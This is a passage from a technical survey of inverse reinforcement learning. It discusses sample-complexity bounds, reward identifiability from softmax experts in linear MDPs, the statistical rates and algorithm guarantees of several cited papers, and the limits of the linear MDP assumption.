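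With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated loss is within ε of the true loss for every candidate reward at once. If the threshold is ε, the algorithm then accepts every feasible reward, and any other reward it accepts has a loss of at most 2ε. These are the numbers of episodes that suffice with n states and k actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors other than log(1/δ):

| Type of MDP | Expert's episodes | Exploration episodes |
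|---|---|---|
| Finite | H³nk log(1/δ)/ε² | H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Finite, linear rewards | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

In a finite MDP, the n inside the bracket disappears if there are only a few candidate rewards.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that any method that can classify all rewards in a finite MDP needs at least the number of exploration episodes in the table, up to logarithmic factors. Metelli and colleagues found the same expression for learning the feasible set with a simulator, but theirs counts single transitions instead of whole episodes. Classifying rewards instead of learning the feasible set therefore doesn't clearly reduce exploration when the state space is small. For linear MDPs there is no matching lower bound, but Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that the factor of d² is unavoidable.

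With 20 steps, 50 features and four actions, the exploration bound for linear MDPs is smaller than the bound for finite MDPs when there are more than about 500 states, but both are very large. For ε = 0.5 and total rewards between −20 and 20, the linear bound is about 32 billion exploration episodes, ignoring constants, and with δ = 0.05 the guarantee also requires about five million expert episodes. A particular problem may need far fewer episodes, but Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments to test this.

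CATY-IRL tests a candidate reward, with some tolerance, and does not propose one. The true reward passes with high probability, but so do all the other feasible rewards, including the zero reward. To choose among them, the observer needs other information, such as the expert's stated preferences.

### What a softmax expert reveals

A softmax expert's log-odds also give the differences in Q between actions. In a linear MDP, Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w for some list w of d weights at each step, so

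λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = (φ(s,a) − φ(s,b))·w

The observer knows everything except w. He can't determine w completely, because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1. If m is the sum of μ(s') over all next states, then φ(s,a)·m = 1 for every state and action. Adding a multiple of m to w therefore adds a constant to Q and doesn't change the policy. The feature differences have rank at most d − 1. If they have that rank, the policy determines Q up to a constant at each step. The soft Bellman equation then gives v, and with a known transition law the observer can recover the reward, again up to a constant at each step.

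This is consistent with the general result that a policy leaves one free number per state, because that result allows any reward. Here the reward must be linear in the features, which excludes most shaped rewards. If no feature is redundant, the rank is d − 1 exactly when constants are the only functions of the state alone that the features can represent.

The two-state example with one feature per destination meets this condition. At A, one action leads to A and the other to B, so a function that gives both actions the same value must have equal weights on the two features. The reward built from v = (1, 0) is no longer a candidate, because it gives different rewards for staying at A and moving from B to A, even though both actions have the same destination. But with one feature for every state-action pair, the features can represent any function of the state, and all the ambiguity returns.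 In the news app, the condition requires the buttons to offer enough different mixes of topics. The observer can then infer how much a softmax reader enjoys each topic relative to the others, but not which articles within a topic she likes.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use similar equations for zero-sum Markov games, where two players act at the same time and one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are in a quantal response equilibrium, meaning that each responds to the other's policy by softmax. Averaging the features over the opponent's choices turns each player's log-odds into linear equations for w. They prove that Q is unique at a given step exactly when these equations, taken over all states, have rank d. For a unique reward, they require the same at all later steps. In a linear MDP the rank can't reach d, for the reason just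 given, so the condition should be rank d − 1, with a constant left free. Liao and colleagues also estimate the set of all rewards that fit, with an error that falls as T^(−1/2), where T is the number of recorded games. This bound still grows with the number of states and requires the players to visit every state often enough. A variant assumes that both policies have a softmax form with known features, and bounds the average error in the policies instead of the error in every state.

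### How much data a softmax expert's reward requires

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is linear in d known features, but allows any known transition law, linear or not, and infinitely many states and actions. Its bound on the squared error in the reward weights falls as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded runs, and doesn't depend on the number of states. The same rate applies to the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over paths and the one under the learned reward. If no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, the divergence approaches, at this same rate, the lowest value any weights can achieve.

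The paper also proves that whether a change to the weights affects the expert's behaviour doesn't depend on the true weights. The bound requires that every change affects it, so the observer can check this at any weights. The easiest choice is zero, where the expert acts at random. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, the observer can simulate random paths, add up the features along each, and check that the covariance matrix of these totals is invertible.

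For example, suppose the two-state MDP with two actions starts from A, and its only feature counts the times the expert acts at B. If the expert chooses at random, the count is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25 and the weight is identifiable. If both actions instead switch state, the count is always 1, so its variance is zero and the weight cannot be identified.

An observer who only wants to copy the expert can skip the reward and fit her policy directly. The error again falls as 1/N if her log-odds are linear in a few known features. IRL has the advantage when a simple reward leads to a complicated policy. But IRL also requires solving the decision process for the weights the observer tries, and the theorem bounds only the number of demonstrations, not this computation.

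Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do not use a list of reward features in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their expert has an infinite horizon and a finite set of actions, and the data are one long record of her behaviour. Because her policy does not determine v, they choose the v that gives the smallest average squared reward over the states and actions she visits. The resulting reward is unique, but it may differ from her true reward. In the two-state example, if she picks each action half of the time, the method returns zero everywhere, even if her true reward is the one built from v = (1, 0).

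The method first estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, for instance with a neural network. It then takes λ log π and adds the shaping term v(s) − γE[v(s')] that makes the result as small as possible. This step is an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in λ log π.

For the main rate, Belomestny and colleagues assume that the record soon forgets where it began, that differences in Q between actions are bounded, and that Q is smooth of order β, which roughly means that it has β derivatives. If the state has q coordinates, the average squared error in the chosen reward is of order

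N^(−2β/(2β+q))

up to logarithmic factors, where N is now the number of recorded steps. They prove that no method can achieve a better rate for the related problem in which v is fixed in advance. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes four times as much data when there are four coordinates, and 64 times as much when there are 20. Smoothness therefore removes the dependence on the number of states, but a large number of coordinates is still a problem.

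The projection requires the transition law and the long-run frequencies of the states, which the observer may not know. A second version of the method estimates the required quantities from the record and approximates the transition law with p basis functions. This adds an error of order p^(−β/q), so this version also scales poorly with the number of coordinates.

Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, analyse an algorithm for finite MDPs that needs a simulator but no formula for the transition law. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. It updates the policy by estimating Q-values from simulated runs and applying the softmax rule. Instead of discounting rewards within a run, it ends the run with probability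 1 − γ after each step. It then lowers the weights of features that the policy collects more of than the expert does, and raises the weights of those it collects less of.

Renard and colleagues prove that an expected O(1/ε²) simulated samples are enough to find a reward under which the expert's average loss exceeds the loss under the best reward in the class by at most ε. If the expert visits every state often enough and some reward in the class fits the expert exactly, O(1/ε⁴) samples bring the learned policy's action probabilities within ε of the expert's in every state. The exponent doubles because the loss is proportional to a KL divergence, which is at least twice the square of the distance between the two policies' action probabilities.

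The first bound is less useful for large MDPs than it looks, because each update simulates runs from every state-action pair. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible when there are many pairs. The theorem also sets a minimum length for the demonstrations but no minimum number, which can't be right. Suppose there is a single state, γ is near zero, and an expert with λ = 1 picks each of two actions half the time. From one recorded run, the algorithm learns a reward that favours the first action she took as much as the weights allow. If the largest allowed gap between the two actions' rewards is 1, her loss under this reward is about 0.12 however long the algorithm runs. Renard and colleagues miss this because their proof leaves out how the learned weights depend on the demonstrations.

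### Where the linear assumption could hold

Lazzati and colleagues call the assumptions of linear MDPs "overly strong" for consistent use in real applications. One reason is that the transition probabilities must form a low-rank table, with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every next state. A list of d features can describe this table exactly only if its rank is at most d. When transitions are deterministic, every row contains a single 1, so the rank equals the number of states that the agent can reach in one step from some state. A deterministic maze with 10,000 cells therefore needs about 10,000 features, so the linear assumption does not make the problem smaller.

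The assumption suits environments where an action chooses between a few broad outcomes and chance determines the details, as in the news app. It also holds if the states fall into a few groups and every action has the same reward and the same next-state probabilities throughout a group. An observer with a proposed list of features can first check that some fixed weighted sum of them equals 1 for every state and action, since otherwise the probabilities can't add up to 1. If the transition table is known, the observer can also check whether each of its columns is a weighted sum of the features.

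In a low-rank MDP, the transitions have the same form as in a linear MDP, but the observer has to learn the features from data. Linear MDPs are a special case. Lazzati and colleagues point out that their negative result holds for any class that contains linear MDPs, so learning the feasible set of a low-rank MDP also takes a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states. Their definition of compatibility applies to any MDP, but their bounds for CATY-IRL in large state spaces require known features. They suggest future work on more general function classes, fixed datasets without exploration and suboptimal experts.

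A neural network could learn features that predict the next state well, but small errors add up. If the best linear fit puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states, the value of a policy over 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1 can be off by as much as 3.6. The tolerance in the earlier calculation was 0.5. Learned features are safer when used only for the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows features from a pretrained model, and if they can't represent the true reward exactly, the method still finds nearly the best fit they allow.

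An observer with only one candidate reward can test whether it is compatible with the expert's behaviour without using any features. He averages the total reward that the expert's recorded runs would have earned under the candidate, trains an agent on the same reward, and compares the two scores. By a standard bound for averages, about 12,000 runs of 20 steps are enough to estimate the expert's score to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, however many states there are. If the agent clearly outscores the expert, the observer can reject the candidate, even if the agent is still far from optimal. If it doesn't, the candidate may fit, or the training may have stopped too early.
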